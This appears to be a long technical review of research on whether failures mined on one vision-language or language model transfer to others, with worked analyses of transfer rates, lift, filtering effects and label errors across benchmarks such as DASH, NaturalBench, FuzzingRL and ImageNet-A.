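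Moving from LLaVA to LLaVA-1.5 raised the score from 6.0% to 24.7%, more than any change of encoder did. Both models used the same CLIP encoder and image size, but their training data and language model versions differed. Adding DINOv2 to LLaVA-1.5 raised the score by only another 6.6 points, to 31.3%. Li and colleagues reached the same score with a smaller LLaVA-1.5 by changing how it decodes, without adding a second encoder.

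Studies of VLM design also swap encoders, but they test on ordinary benchmarks instead of mined failures. *LLaVA-MORE* (2025) found that encoders trained on images with captions, such as CLIP and SigLIP, consistently outperformed DINOv2, probably because their features are easier for a language model to use. *VideoLLaMA 3* (2025) compared three frozen caption-trained encoders and got the best results from SigLIP, especially on detailed tasks that involve text.

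*A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) shows which skills depend on the vision encoder. With the same language model and the same small image size, replacing CLIP with SigLIP2 raised the score for reading text in photographs from 32.6 to 37.6. The score on POPE, a test of whether VLMs report objects that aren't in the picture, hardly changed (89.2 and 89.4). A SigLIP2 encoder that takes larger images scored 26.2 on questions about documents, compared with 14.2 for CLIP, but only 84.9 on POPE. Failures to read small print are therefore likely to depend on the encoder and its image size, while inventing objects seems to depend more on other parts of the system.

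All of these comparisons report average scores rather than which questions each system got wrong, so they can't give a transfer rate between two VLMs with the same encoder or a lift over two VLMs with different ones. On the available evidence, sharing an encoder makes a common failure more likely, since changing the encoder removes some of the failures. But two systems can share an encoder without sharing its failures, as LLaVA-1.5 answers correctly about photographs that CLIP's matching confuses. Systems with different encoders can also fail on the same inputs, since LLaVA failed on most of the MMVP pairs even with an encoder that tells them apart.

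## Test images mined on a few models and run on many

Average scores can't show whether two VLMs get the same questions wrong, but researchers can test this by mining images on one or a few models, then running the same images on models that weren't used in the mining. Three large studies did this, and the new models failed often in each. Their failure rate depended heavily on how many models had to fail on an image before it was added to the set.

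### Images mined on one model at a time

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, mined one kind of failure, in which a VLM reports an object that isn't in the picture. They asked "Can you see a leopard in this image?", and the same for 379 other objects, and looked for photographs without the object that still got the answer "yes". For each object, the search works as follows:

1. A language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that often go with the object but don't contain it, such as a bird feeder in a garden for a hummingbird.
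2. One version of the tool uses these descriptions directly as search queries. The other generates an image from each description, then adjusts the generator's input so that the VLM becomes more likely to answer "yes" and a separate object detector less likely to find the object.
3. The tool retrieves 20 similar photographs for each query from ReLAION-5B, a huge web collection of captioned images. It keeps those where the VLM answers "yes" and the detector's confidence is below 10%.
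4. It retrieves the 50 nearest neighbours of each photograph it kept, applies the same test, and groups the survivors into clusters of similar pictures.

A cluster is like a failure category, but it consists of pictures instead of a description. For example, PaliGemma wrongly detected a leopard in photographs of beads and a ptarmigan (a mountain bird) in photographs of bare mountainsides, perhaps because several American peaks are named after the bird.

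Augustin and colleagues ran the search separately on three source models: PaliGemma and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT, one with the language model Vicuna and one with Mistral. The searches produced about 950,000 images in 19,000 clusters. They tested other VLMs on the same images and questions. The table gives the average transfer rate over all the sets for the six VLMs that were never source models.

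| Target model | Vision encoder | Transfer rate | Says "yes" when the object is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prismatic | CLIP | 60% | 83% |
| Prismatic | SigLIP | 43% | 77% |
| LLaVA-NeXT with Llama | CLIP | 31% | 81% |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | its own | 19% | 85% |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion parameters | its own | 18% | 85% |
| Llama 3.2-VL | its own | 11% | 80% |

The same images thus transfer widely to some targets and very little to others. Even the source models did not fail on all their own images once the question was reworded. Averaged over eleven wordings, the two LLaVA-NeXT models still wrongly answered "yes" for about 80% of them and PaliGemma for 72%. PaliGemma answered "yes" for only 31% when asked "Is OBJ in the image?", which is close to a question from its training.

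The language model made a large difference to the failure rate. The three LLaVA-NeXT models have the same architecture, training procedure and CLIP vision encoder. On the images mined on PaliGemma, the version built on Vicuna failed on about 46%, the one built on Mistral on 27% and the one built on Llama on 24%.

Sharing an encoder with the source model made surprisingly little difference. The two Prismatic models differ only in their encoders. The one with CLIP failed 1.3 and 1.5 times as often as the one with SigLIP on images mined on the two LLaVA-NeXT models, which use CLIP, and 1.4 times as often on images mined on PaliGemma, which uses SigLIP. The Prismatic model with CLIP seems more inclined to answer "yes" in general. The comparison is imperfect because the tool used CLIP to retrieve photographs for all three source models, so CLIP influenced every set.

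### Requiring several models to fail

Augustin and colleagues also built a smaller benchmark, DASH-B. They kept only images on which Qwen2-VL (the 72-billion-parameter version) and Llama 3.2-VL also failed, to remove errors specific to the three source models. They then chose 70 objects and had two people check every image, which left 1,341 images.

LLaVA-NeXT with Llama, which was not used for mining or filtering, failed on 31% of the original images on average and on 63% of those in DASH-B. The extra filter probably explains most of the increase, though the choice of objects may explain some of it.

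An invented example shows why a filter has this effect. Suppose 2% of the images in a pool are hard for every model. Each model fails on 80% of the hard images and on a random 4% of the rest. We keep the images that a certain number of models all fail on, then test a new model on them.

| Models that must fail | Share of the pool kept | New model's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5.5% |
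| 1 | 5.5% | 26% |
| 2 | 1.4% | 72% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 80% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 80% |

Every row tests the same new model. Most images mined on one source model are random errors that other models don't repeat. Two models rarely fail on the same image by chance, so filtering with a second model removes most of these errors, and a third removes almost all the rest. A high transfer rate on a filtered set is therefore partly a result of the filtering. It is evidence that some images are hard for most models, but the 80% in the last row applies to less than 1% of the pool.

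Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on real models in *ImageNet-D*. They used Stable Diffusion to generate pictures of 113 kinds of object with 547 unusual backgrounds, textures and materials, such as a backpack in a wheat field. CLIP recognised the object in about 95% of the pictures. They then kept only the pictures that every "surrogate" model misclassified, and increased the number of surrogates from one to eight. They tested three models that weren't surrogates, a smaller CLIP and the VLMs LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. All three became less accurate as the number of surrogates grew, and the decline slowed after four, roughly as in the invented example.

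The final set uses four surrogates and contains 4,835 pictures checked by people. Each model below was also tested on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

| Target model | Correct on ImageNet | Correct on ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 (an ordinary image classifier) | 67.7% | 12.6% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0% | 21.9% |
| LLaVA | 79.3% | 49.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 85.8% | 64.8% |
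| LLaVA-1.5 | 89.1% | 72.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8% | 72.0% |

Three of the four surrogates were versions of CLIP, so the filter could have let through failures that only CLIP models share. The results don't suggest this, since the ordinary classifiers did worse than the CLIP models that weren't surrogates. The classifiers also did much worse on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual settings, so they may do badly on unfamiliar pictures in general.

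Zhang and colleagues asked each VLM to choose between two categories, the correct one and the wrong one that CLIP ViT-L/14 rated highest. Random guessing would score 50%, so LLaVA did no better than chance. The question also tests whether a VLM repeats CLIP's mistake, and the LLaVA models are likely to do so because they use CLIP ViT-L/14 as their image encoder. One of the surrogates is therefore part of the models that were supposed to be unseen. All these VLMs are several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current systems would do.

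### Mined images compared with ordinary ones

Zhang and colleagues also applied their filter to ImageNet's own photographs, which makes it possible to estimate lift. The base failure rate is the model's error rate on all of ImageNet, and the transfer rate is its error rate on the photographs that all four surrogates got wrong.

| Target model | Wrong on all of ImageNet | Wrong on the surrogates' shared failures | Lift |
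|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 32.1% | 88.9% | 2.8 |
| LLaVA | 20.7% | 58.6% | 2.8 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 11.2% | 34.8% | 3.1 |

The true lift is somewhat higher, because the base failure rate includes the shared failures. The three targets have very similar lifts. Their transfer rates range from 35% to 89% mostly because some targets fail more often in general.

*NaturalBench* (2024) also included a baseline and tested far more VLMs. It searched Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs, for pairs of photographs whose captions both CLIP and BLIP-2 (another model that scores how well images match text) mixed up. For example, a model might rate the first photograph as a better match for the second caption than for its own. GPT-4 then used only the two captions to write questions with opposite answers for the two photographs, and two people checked each answer.

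The English part of the benchmark has 7,600 image-question pairs in groups of four, made by pairing each of two photographs with each of two questions. About half come from Flickr30K and the rest from DOCCI. DOCCI has longer captions, so the researchers mined it with versions of CLIP that can read long texts. A model gets credit for a group only if it answers all four correctly, so guessing scores about 6%.

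The published results cover 55 VLMs. LLaVA-1.5 scored 12.7% or 14.8%, depending on its size, GPT-4o scored 39.6%, and people scored 92.1%. A later revision added two newer models, OpenAI's o3, which scored 55.1%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 47.3%. On individual questions, o3 answered 86.1% correctly and people 97.5%. The failures had therefore become less common by 2025 but still occurred often.

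For the baseline, the researchers gave GPT-4 the captions of randomly paired Flickr30K photographs. The table compares the share of groups that each VLM got entirely right.

| VLM | Mined pairs | Random pairs | Lift in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT with Mistral | 15.9% | 86.0% | 6.0 |
| InternLM-XC2 | 29.0% | 84.5% | 4.6 |
| BLIP-3 | 15.2% | 69.0% | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o | 38.3% | 72.5% | 2.2 |

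Pairs that CLIP and BLIP-2 mix up are clearly much harder for VLMs than random pairs. But this baseline has the same weakness as MultiMon's. Two random photographs differ in almost everything, so we can't tell how much of the extra difficulty comes from choosing pairs that the models mix up and how much comes from the mined pictures being similar.

It is also odd that GPT-4o did worse than LLaVA-NeXT on the random pairs, when it did much better on the mined pairs. Some of the random questions may be faulty, since GPT-4 wrote them without seeing the photographs and the researchers don't mention checking them. If so, the base failure rates are too high and the lifts too low.

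As with MMVP, much of the difficulty lies in how the VLM turns what it sees into an answer. Many VLMs gave the same answer to both photographs in a pair. When the researchers adjusted the cut-off between the two answers separately for each group, so that each answer appeared twice, GPT-4o's score rose from 40.5% to 75.6% and that of the larger LLaVA-1.5 from 14.4% to 49.7%. Part of this gain is automatic, because random guessing gets one group in six right when each answer must appear twice, compared with one in sixteen otherwise. The rest suggests that the VLMs often detected the difference between photographs that CLIP had confused, but too weakly to overcome a preference for one answer.

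VLMs with a CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder score from 3.8% for Otter, an early model, to 29.3% for the largest Molmo. This range also suggests that the vision encoder matters less than we might expect.

### Wrong answer keys pass every filter

Adding models to the filter removes images that a model got wrong by chance but keeps photographs with wrong labels, so a stricter filter leaves a higher proportion of mislabeled photographs. The measured rates of label error are high enough for this to matter.

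*NaturalBench* found about 2,000 pairs of captioned photographs that both CLIP and BLIP-2 had mixed up, but annotators discarded about 800 of them because one caption described both photographs. So for about 40% of the pairs that both models "failed", the captions did not clearly determine the right match.

Augustin and colleagues checked 3,800 of the original DASH images mined on PaliGemma, ten for each object, and found that 5.2% contained the object and another 7.8% were ambiguous. These errors matter little for a target that fails on 50% of the images, but a good deal for Llama 3.2-VL, which answered "yes" to about 10% of this set. If it recognises objects here as often as it does elsewhere (80% of the time), about 4 of those 10 points are correct answers. By the same reasoning, perhaps a third of the images that pass both extra models in the DASH-B filter contain the object. The true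 share is probably lower, since the detector tends to miss small or unusual objects, which a VLM may miss too. Either way, DASH-B would be much less reliable if two people had not checked each image.

Zhang and colleagues also had people check ImageNet-D, but they don't report a similar check of the ImageNet photographs that all four surrogates got wrong. Faulty labels among those photographs could explain why the targets did worse on them than on ImageNet-D.

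### Fairness to the source models

A benchmark built from mined failures may be harder for the models that helped to build it than for other models of equal ability. The most thorough test of this is a 2021 study of language models by Phang and colleagues. They filtered four standard test sets separately with each of 18 models. For each filter model, they trained many small classifiers on its internal representations of the examples and removed the examples that these classifiers usually got right. They then ran all 18 models on each filtered set.

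Stronger filter models produced harder tests for all the models. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. Random guessing would score about 33%.

The filter also changed the ranking of the models. A model usually fell several places, and never rose, when the test had been filtered by a copy of the same pretrained model. The copies were fine-tuned separately, so this disadvantage must come from their shared pretraining. The order of the other models also shifted depending on which model did the filtering. Phang and colleagues suggest that these shifts may be partly noise, because scores on the hardest sets were so close that a few examples could change a model's rank.

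The same disadvantage appeared in tests that people wrote to defeat a particular model. In the second and third rounds of ANLI, one such test set, people wrote examples to defeat RoBERTa-large. Most models scored at about chance on these rounds, but RoBERTa-large scored markedly below it.

Filtering with several different models should spread the disadvantage among them, and Phang and colleagues suggest this as a possible remedy. They note that it would take more resources and would not resolve disputed labels. On the two test sets for which they had individual annotators' labels, stronger filters kept examples on which the annotators agreed less.

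The DASH results include a small version of the 2021 test for VLMs. On the images mined on PaliGemma, LLaVA-NeXT with Vicuna failed 1.7 times as often as LLaVA-NeXT with Mistral. The order reverses on the images mined on the Mistral version. That model failed on all of them, because the images were selected for making it fail, while the Vicuna version failed on only about two thirds. Comparing the two on that set alone would wrongly favor the Vicuna version.

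The disadvantage is harder to see in the finished benchmarks. Augustin and colleagues leave the two filter models out of their DASH-B results and warn that the scores of the three source models are biased. The Mistral version of LLaVA-NeXT, a source model, failed on 70% of the DASH-B images, compared with 63% for the Llama version, which wasn't a source model. But the Mistral version also did slightly worse on the images mined on PaliGemma, where neither version had a disadvantage. PaliGemma, another source model, failed on 74% of DASH-B, and Ovis2-2B, a small VLM that wasn't used to build the benchmark, failed on 73%.

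*NaturalBench* offers another rough check, because BLIP-2 helped to mine its Flickr30K questions but not its DOCCI ones. On yes-or-no questions, the larger BLIP-2 model scored 6.1% on the Flickr30K part and 12.1% on the DOCCI part. The larger LLaVA-1.5, which is unrelated to BLIP-2, also gained six points, from 9.1% to 15.1%, so BLIP-2's lower Flickr30K score may not be due to its role in the mining. The DOCCI questions may just be easier for weaker models. A proper test would repeat the 2021 design with VLMs, filtering one pool of images with each model in turn and ranking all the models on every resulting set.

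## Automated searches aimed at one model and replayed on others

ImageNet-D and NaturalBench start from a pool of images and keep those that certain models get wrong. By contrast, an adaptive search uses each answer to decide what to try next, so it gets better at making one model fail. It can do this by finding questions that are hard for most models or by exploiting weaknesses peculiar to that model. Only the questions that are hard for most models are useful for testing other models, and researchers can count them by replaying all the questions on those models.

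### A question writer trained against one VLM

In FuzzingRL, Xu and colleagues train a small VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to write questions that a larger model from the same family, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, gets wrong. They first train the writer on example questions so that it keeps to the required format. Then they repeat these steps over several rounds:

1. The writer receives a photograph and one of 24 skills to test, such as counting or recognising a material. It writes several questions in different styles, which include negation and hypothetical changes to the scene.
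2. The target answers each question.
3. A judge gives each question a score of 1 if the answer was wrong, 0 if it was right, and −1 if nobody could answer the question from the photograph.
4. The questions with the highest and lowest scores form a pair, and training makes the writer favour the first over the second.

The main term that training minimises in step 4 is −log σ(*β*Δ), where Δ is how much training has widened the gap between the log-probabilities of the two questions, *β* sets the strength of the effect, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Both questions in a pair concern the same photograph and skill, so training rewards better wording and a better choice of style rather than a difficult photograph.

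GPT-4o marks each answer five times, and a person marks it instead if the verdicts vary too much or GPT-4o reports low confidence. GPT-4o's confident verdicts matched those of human annotators 88% of the time, and its other verdicts matched 61% of the time.

The target answered 86.58% of the questions correctly at the start and 65.53% after four rounds, so its error rate rose from 13.4% to 34.5%, which is 2.6 times the starting rate.

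Xu and colleagues then froze the writer and had it write one question per skill for photographs kept out of training. They asked five other VLMs these questions without first removing any the models found easy, and people marked the answers.

| VLM | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.86% | 16.14% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 78.71% | 21.29% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73.78% | 26.22% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 69.58% | 30.42% |
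| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 67.45% | 32.55% |

Human marking strengthens this test because people can catch at least some of the faulty answer keys that would otherwise make failures appear to transfer. *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) generated 2.5 million pairs of yes/no questions from the annotations of two photograph collections. Qwen3-VL-8B was marked wrong on at least one question in 22.2% of the pairs, but many of these apparent failures were not the model's errors. Xu and colleagues also report that people answered 100% of their questions correctly, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because human judgement also decided which answers were correct.

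### What the transfer table leaves out

All five VLMs made a fair number of mistakes, but the table doesn't show that training the question writer caused them. Xu and colleagues report that the trained writer lowered accuracy more than either of two untrained writers did, although their table has results only for the trained one. Llama 3.2 Vision got 30.42% of the trained writer's questions wrong, which would be 2.5 times its error rate on an untrained writer's questions if that rate were 12%, but only 1.2 times if it were 25%.

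The order of the models doesn't help much either, since a weak model would do worse than a strong one on almost any set of questions. Qwen3-VL-32B comes from the same family as the target and did worse than Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older model. It may have inherited some of the target's weaknesses, or it may simply be worse at questions about this kind of photograph.

Another set of results seems to contain the missing baseline, but it probably describes the training target rather than GPT-4o. Xu and colleagues compare several question writers by how often their questions fool a test model, which the paper identifies as GPT-4o. The trained writer fools it 34.47% of the time, while GPT-4o as a question writer fools it 7.59% of the time. But in the transfer table GPT-4o gets only 16.14% wrong, and 34.47% is exactly the training target's error rate (100 − 65.53).

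A second match suggests the same thing. The comparison gives fooling rates of 6.71% and 14.67% for questions written by Qwen2.5-VL-72B without and with the eight styles in its prompt. Elsewhere, the paper gives accuracies of 93.29% and 85.33% for the same two conditions, with Qwen2.5-VL-32B answering. In both conditions, the fooling rate and the accuracy add up to exactly 100%, so "GPT-4o" is most likely a labelling error. If it is, the comparison shows that the trained writer is much better than the others at fooling the model it trained against, but gives no evidence about transfer.

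GPT-4o may also have done well in the transfer table partly because it was the judge. When GPT-4o was confident, its verdict determined whether a question was rewarded, so most of the writer's rewards came from questions on which GPT-4o disagreed with the target. GPT-4o could presumably answer many of those questions itself.

### Longer training helps only against the target

FuzzingRL's most useful result shows how transfer changes during training. After each training round, Xu and colleagues tested the writer on the target and on three VLMs not used in training. The target's error rate rose in every round, but the other three models' error rates peaked at about the fourth round and could fall with further training. Xu and colleagues suggest that the writer had specialised too far in the target, and they use the fourth-round version for their transfer table.

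Suppose, for example, that the writer can ask ordinary questions, questions that are hard for most VLMs, and questions that exploit a quirk of the target model.

| Questions | Target wrong | Other VLMs wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All ordinary | 13% | 12% |
| All hard for most VLMs | 35% | 30% |
| Half hard for most VLMs, half aimed at the quirk | 48% | 20% |
| All aimed at the quirk | 60% | 10% |

Early in training, the writer moves from ordinary questions to hard ones, and every model's error rate rises. Later, it can increase its reward only by moving towards the quirk, so the target's error rate keeps rising while the other models' rates fall. The reward depends only on the target's answers, so it does not discourage this.

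A developer who judges the search by the target's error rate would keep training past the fourth round and end up with a worse test for other models. Testing on a few other models during training avoids this, but their results then determine when to stop, so a model with no influence on the stopping point would give a fairer measure of transfer. If the three VLMs are among the five in the transfer table, their results there are close to the peak. Rewarding a question only when several different VLMs get it wrong might also help, much as a second or third model in a filter removes random errors, but Xu and colleagues train against a single target.

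Xu and colleagues also describe patterns in the questions that caused errors. VLMs could change their answer when "closer to you" became "closer to the camera", tended to say "yes" to yes/no questions, and often miscounted more than five objects. They also struggled when asked how many cars there would be if 20 more arrived. Several models may share these kinds of failure, but the researchers illustrate them with examples and don't count how often each occurs in each model.

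### Meeting assistants and the transfer matrix

Khairy and colleagues replayed individual failures of text-only meeting assistants and used three models as sources, so their results show transfer in both directions. In their search, a planner model uses the scores from earlier questions to choose which kind of reasoning to test next, such as recalling who said what, but has no access to the transcript. A second model turns the plan into natural questions. A scoring model rates each answer from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the transcript and for completeness, and an answer that scores 3 or less on either counts as a failure.

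In a comparison on five transcripts, the full adaptive search found failures on 7.1% of its questions, compared with 2.9% when the tool chose the kinds of reasoning at random.

The table gives the share of each source model's failures that other models repeated.

| Target model | 177 failures mined on GPT-5.2-chat | 349 failures mined on GPT-4.1 | 523 failures mined on GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
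| GPT-5.2-chat | – | 20% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 51% | – | 33% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 54% | 53% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 52% | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 67% | 62% |

Among the OpenAI models, 51% to 54% of failures transfer from a stronger model to a weaker one. From a weaker model to a stronger one, only 17% to 20% transfer to GPT-5.2-chat, and 33% transfer from GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-4.1. Most of the gap arises because the number of shared failures is similar in both directions but is divided by different totals.

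| Pair of models | Stronger model's failures that transfer | Weaker model's failures that transfer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-chat and GPT-4.1 | 90 of 177 | 70 of 349 |
| GPT-5.2-chat and GPT-4.1-mini | 96 of 177 | 89 of 523 |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini | 185 of 349 | 173 of 523 |

The last pair, the closest in ability, has lifts of about 3.5 and 3.3 if we use the failure rates from the searches (15.3% and 10.1%) as base rates.

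The matrix also doesn't show how often each source model fails again when rerun on its own questions. GPT-5.2-chat has a failure rate of 32.4% over the whole pool of 1,047 questions, which is only possible if it failed on nearly all 177 of its own. The same is true of the other two source models. Either nearly all of these failures happened again on a second run, which is unlikely, or Khairy and colleagues counted the original failures without a new run.

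### Lift for DeepSeek and Llama

DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B come from other developers and weren't source models. Khairy and colleagues write that the transfer rates for these two broadly track each model's overall failure rate, 48.2% for DeepSeek and 64.4% for Llama. Dividing the transfer rates by these figures gives lifts of 0.9 to 1.1 for DeepSeek and 0.96 to 1.04 for Llama. At face value, the failures mined on OpenAI models would not help predict failures on the other two.

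That conclusion would be wrong, because the overall failure rates come from the same mined questions. They are just weighted averages of the rows in the matrix. For DeepSeek:

(177 × 54% + 349 × 52% + 523 × 44%) ÷ 1,049 ≈ 48.3%

The total is 1,049 instead of 1,047 because the matrix includes two duplicates. Dividing a row's entries by their own average gives figures around 1 whatever the true lift is. The calculation does show that the choice of source model makes little difference to these two targets, although DeepSeek did somewhat better on the questions from the weakest source.

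To calculate the actual lift, we need the base failure rates of DeepSeek and Llama, which Khairy and colleagues don't report. But a lift of 1 would require DeepSeek to fail on about half of comparable unmined questions and Llama on almost two thirds. This is hard to believe because a search designed to make GPT-4.1-mini fail succeeded on only 15.3% of its questions. The table shows the lift under two assumed base failure rates.

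| Assumed base failure rate | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2.9 to 3.6 | 4.1 to 4.5 |
| 30% | 1.5 to 1.8 | 2.1 to 2.2 |

The failures therefore probably transfer across developers, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Anyone could measure it better with the published benchmark, which also includes 1,962 questions that the same tool wrote about the same transcripts and that the source models answered well. Running DeepSeek and Llama on these would show how much more often they fail on questions that a source model also failed.

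### Questions that every model fails

All five models failed on 124 of the 1,047 questions, or 11.8%. Suppose that, among the questions from one source, each of the other models failed independently. For GPT-5.2-chat's questions, the chance that all four others fail would then be 0.51 × 0.54 × 0.54 × 0.65, or about 10%, which gives 17 questions. The same calculation gives 13 questions for GPT-4.1 and 8 for GPT-4.1-mini, for a total of 38. The actual number is more than three times that, so the models' failures cluster on the same questions.

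Khairy and colleagues conclude that these questions are hard because of the transcripts, not a weakness in any one model. But some may only seem hard because of scoring errors. If the scoring model misreads a passage, it will mark down every assistant that reads it correctly. In a test on separate transcripts, independent judges agreed with about 85% of the failures the scoring model flagged. The share of false failures could be higher among the 124, just as wrong labels make up a larger share of an image set after strict filtering.

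Failure categories recurred more widely than individual questions. All eight categories that Khairy and colleagues identified appear in all three source models. The most common, turning a vague remark into a confident claim, accounts for 25% to 29% of each model's failures. The shares of other categories vary more between models. Attributing a statement to the wrong speaker makes up 10.7% of GPT-5.2-chat's failures and 19.5% of GPT-4.1-mini's, while invented action items are most common in GPT-5.2-chat. A language model derived the categories from the failures of all three models together, so some overlap was to be expected.

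### Strength on the task matters

Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation*, found a similar difference between strong and weak models in legal reasoning, factual questions and judgements of politeness. They had a language model read the target's earlier answers, often with its written reasoning, guess at a weakness and write new questions to test the guess. Questions aimed at strong models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o generally transferred to weaker ones such as Llama 3.1 70B.

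OpenAI's o1-mini was an exception. It did well on standard benchmarks, but in a forecasting test, the questions aimed at it were much easier than those aimed at far weaker models. Brown and colleagues suggest that o1-mini is a poor forecaster. If so, a tester who wants questions that transfer should choose a source model that is strong at the task being tested, because a high general score is not enough.

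The forecasting test also doesn't use an answer key, so errors in a key can't affect it. The model estimates the probability of event A, the probability of event B if A happens, and the probability of both happening. The first two estimates multiplied together should equal the third, and a large gap is a failure whether or not the events happen.

Many entries in their list of discovered weaknesses apply to only some of the models, which seems to conflict with their transfer results. One reason is that they rank weaknesses by novelty, which favours those that don't follow the models' general ability. Questions that only weak models get wrong rank low, while a type of question that the stronger o3-mini fails, about whether repeating a claim makes it seem true, ranks high. The ranking helps describe what is distinctive about a model, but it would be misleading as evidence that failures rarely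 transfer.

### Counting only answers that change

*JevOut* (2026) uses a stricter definition of transfer. It tests systems that choose between fixed options, and looks for natural-sounding context that makes one system switch from the right option to a particular wrong one. It then gives the same context to a second system, counting only decisions that the second system got right without it. The failure transfers only if the second system switches to the same wrong option.

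Most pairs of systems had transfer rates of 21.1% to 31.2%. Two of the systems share an underlying model, but the contexts also transferred to systems outside that pair. These rates are lower than most rates for meeting assistants, but they exclude every failure that the target would have made without the added context, so the two sets can't be compared directly. Calculating a lift would also require knowing how often ordinary context of similar length makes the second system switch to that option.

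Duan and colleagues also start only from questions that a model answers correctly, but they ran VLTest separately on each of eight models and didn't replay the failures. On the four general-purpose VLMs, it found 112 to 250 confirmed failures per 1,000 tests that combined an edited image with a reworded text. This shows that the procedure works on many models, though Duan and colleagues warn against using the rates to rank the models. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) likewise ran a new search on each of 12 language models. With starting questions from the knowledge test MMLU, the models got between 36% and 86% of the generated questions wrong. Jain and colleagues also train a new questioner for each VLM, so their study doesn't test whether one model's failures transfer to others either.

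VLTest could still provide transfer rates with little extra work. Its generators edit images and reword texts in a fixed order that doesn't depend on the model's answers, so two models tested from the same image and text will have faced many of the same inputs. Comparing the logs of their answers would show which failures they share. These inputs also can't become tailored to one model as the FuzzingRL questions did, at least until the tool decides which edits to combine. This doesn't seem to make them less effective. With equal budgets, VLTest's edited images produced 1.8 to 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as a search that used the model's own scores to choose each edit.

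## Larger and newer models

Developers replace their models every few months, so a list of mined failures is more useful if it still applies to the replacement. For models that read images, the evidence is mixed. Photographs that nearly every image classifier got wrong in 2019 now cause few errors, but newer models still fail often at some of the same skills when an automated search generates new questions for them.

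### Photographs that one classifier got wrong

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) introduced ImageNet-A, an early image test made from automatically filtered failures, in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. They downloaded pictures of 200 kinds of object from websites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, then ran two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, on ten crops of each picture. They deleted a picture if either version recognised the object in any crop or gave the right answer more than 15% confidence. They also kept at most 15 pictures of each confusion, such as mixing up Persian cats and lynxes, and chose clear photographs by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 remained after the classifier filtering and 80 reached the final set of 7,500 photographs.

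| Network | Correct on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.2% |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.1% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base | 28.2% |

The graduate students who helped build the set recognised about 90% of the photographs. The newly trained ResNet-50 failed on almost 98% of them, which is effectively the rate at which the source model repeats its own failures. DenseNet-121, which has a different design, did no better.

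Classifiers usually score at least 90% on ImageNet's ordinary photographs of the same 200 kinds of object. Against a base failure rate of 10%, DenseNet-121's 98% failure rate on ImageNet-A would be a lift of almost 10. But the pictures in ImageNet-A came from other websites, where photographs may be harder or have wrong labels. The filter removed a picture if ResNet-50 classified even one crop correctly, and it still kept 11% of the dragonfly pictures, so ResNet-50's ordinary failure rate on them must be higher than 11%. If DenseNet-121 failed on 25% of comparable web pictures, the lift would be about 4.

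Most of what Hendrycks and colleagues tried did little to fix the failures. The best of seven ways of altering the training pictures raised ResNet-50's accuracy to 7.3%, and pretraining on about ten times as many labelled pictures raised it to 11.4%. Training on 80% of ImageNet-A left accuracy on the other 20% below 2%. Changes to the network's design helped most, as the last two rows of the table show.

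### How the scores rose

*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) reports that 801 of 962 models scored below 30% on ImageNet-A. Scores rose quickly only among models that recognised more than 80% of ordinary ImageNet photographs.

Vision encoders trained on billions of captioned web images do much better. *Perception Encoder* (2025) compares several, including its own. Each encoder picks the class name whose embedding best matches the photograph's, without training on ImageNet's labels.

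| Vision encoder | Parameters | Image width (pixels) | Correct on ImageNet | Correct on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, base | 0.1 billion | 224 | 76.2% | 45.1% |
| SigLIP2, base | 0.1 billion | 224 | 78.2% | 55.0% |
| Perception Encoder, base | 0.1 billion | 224 | 78.4% | 62.4% |
| SigLIP, large | 0.3 billion | 384 | 82.1% | 76.5% |
| SigLIP2, large | 0.3 billion | 384 | 83.1% | 84.3% |
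| Perception Encoder, large | 0.3 billion | 336 | 83.5% | 89.0% |
| Perception Encoder, largest | 1.9 billion | 448 | 85.4% | 92.6% |

The last score is slightly above the 90% estimated for people, so by April 2025 the failures mined on ResNet-50 had nearly disappeared from the best encoder.

Both size and newer training methods helped. SigLIP2 beat SigLIP by 8 to 10 points with the same number of parameters and image size. Moving from a base to a large encoder added 27 to 31 points, although the large encoders also take bigger images. Size alone doesn't guarantee a high score. EVA 18B, with 17.5 billion parameters, scored 87.3%, or 88.9% with larger images. The large Perception Encoder did as well as EVA 18B with only 0.3 billion parameters, partly because it was trained to imitate the largest Perception Encoder.

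Training data probably explains much of the change since 2019. The base SigLIP correctly classifies 76.2% of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 45.1% of ImageNet-A, where many classifiers with similar ImageNet accuracy get almost nothing right. The networks that Hendrycks and colleagues tested had learned mostly from the same ImageNet photographs, so some of the failures they shared may have come from a weakness in that training set.

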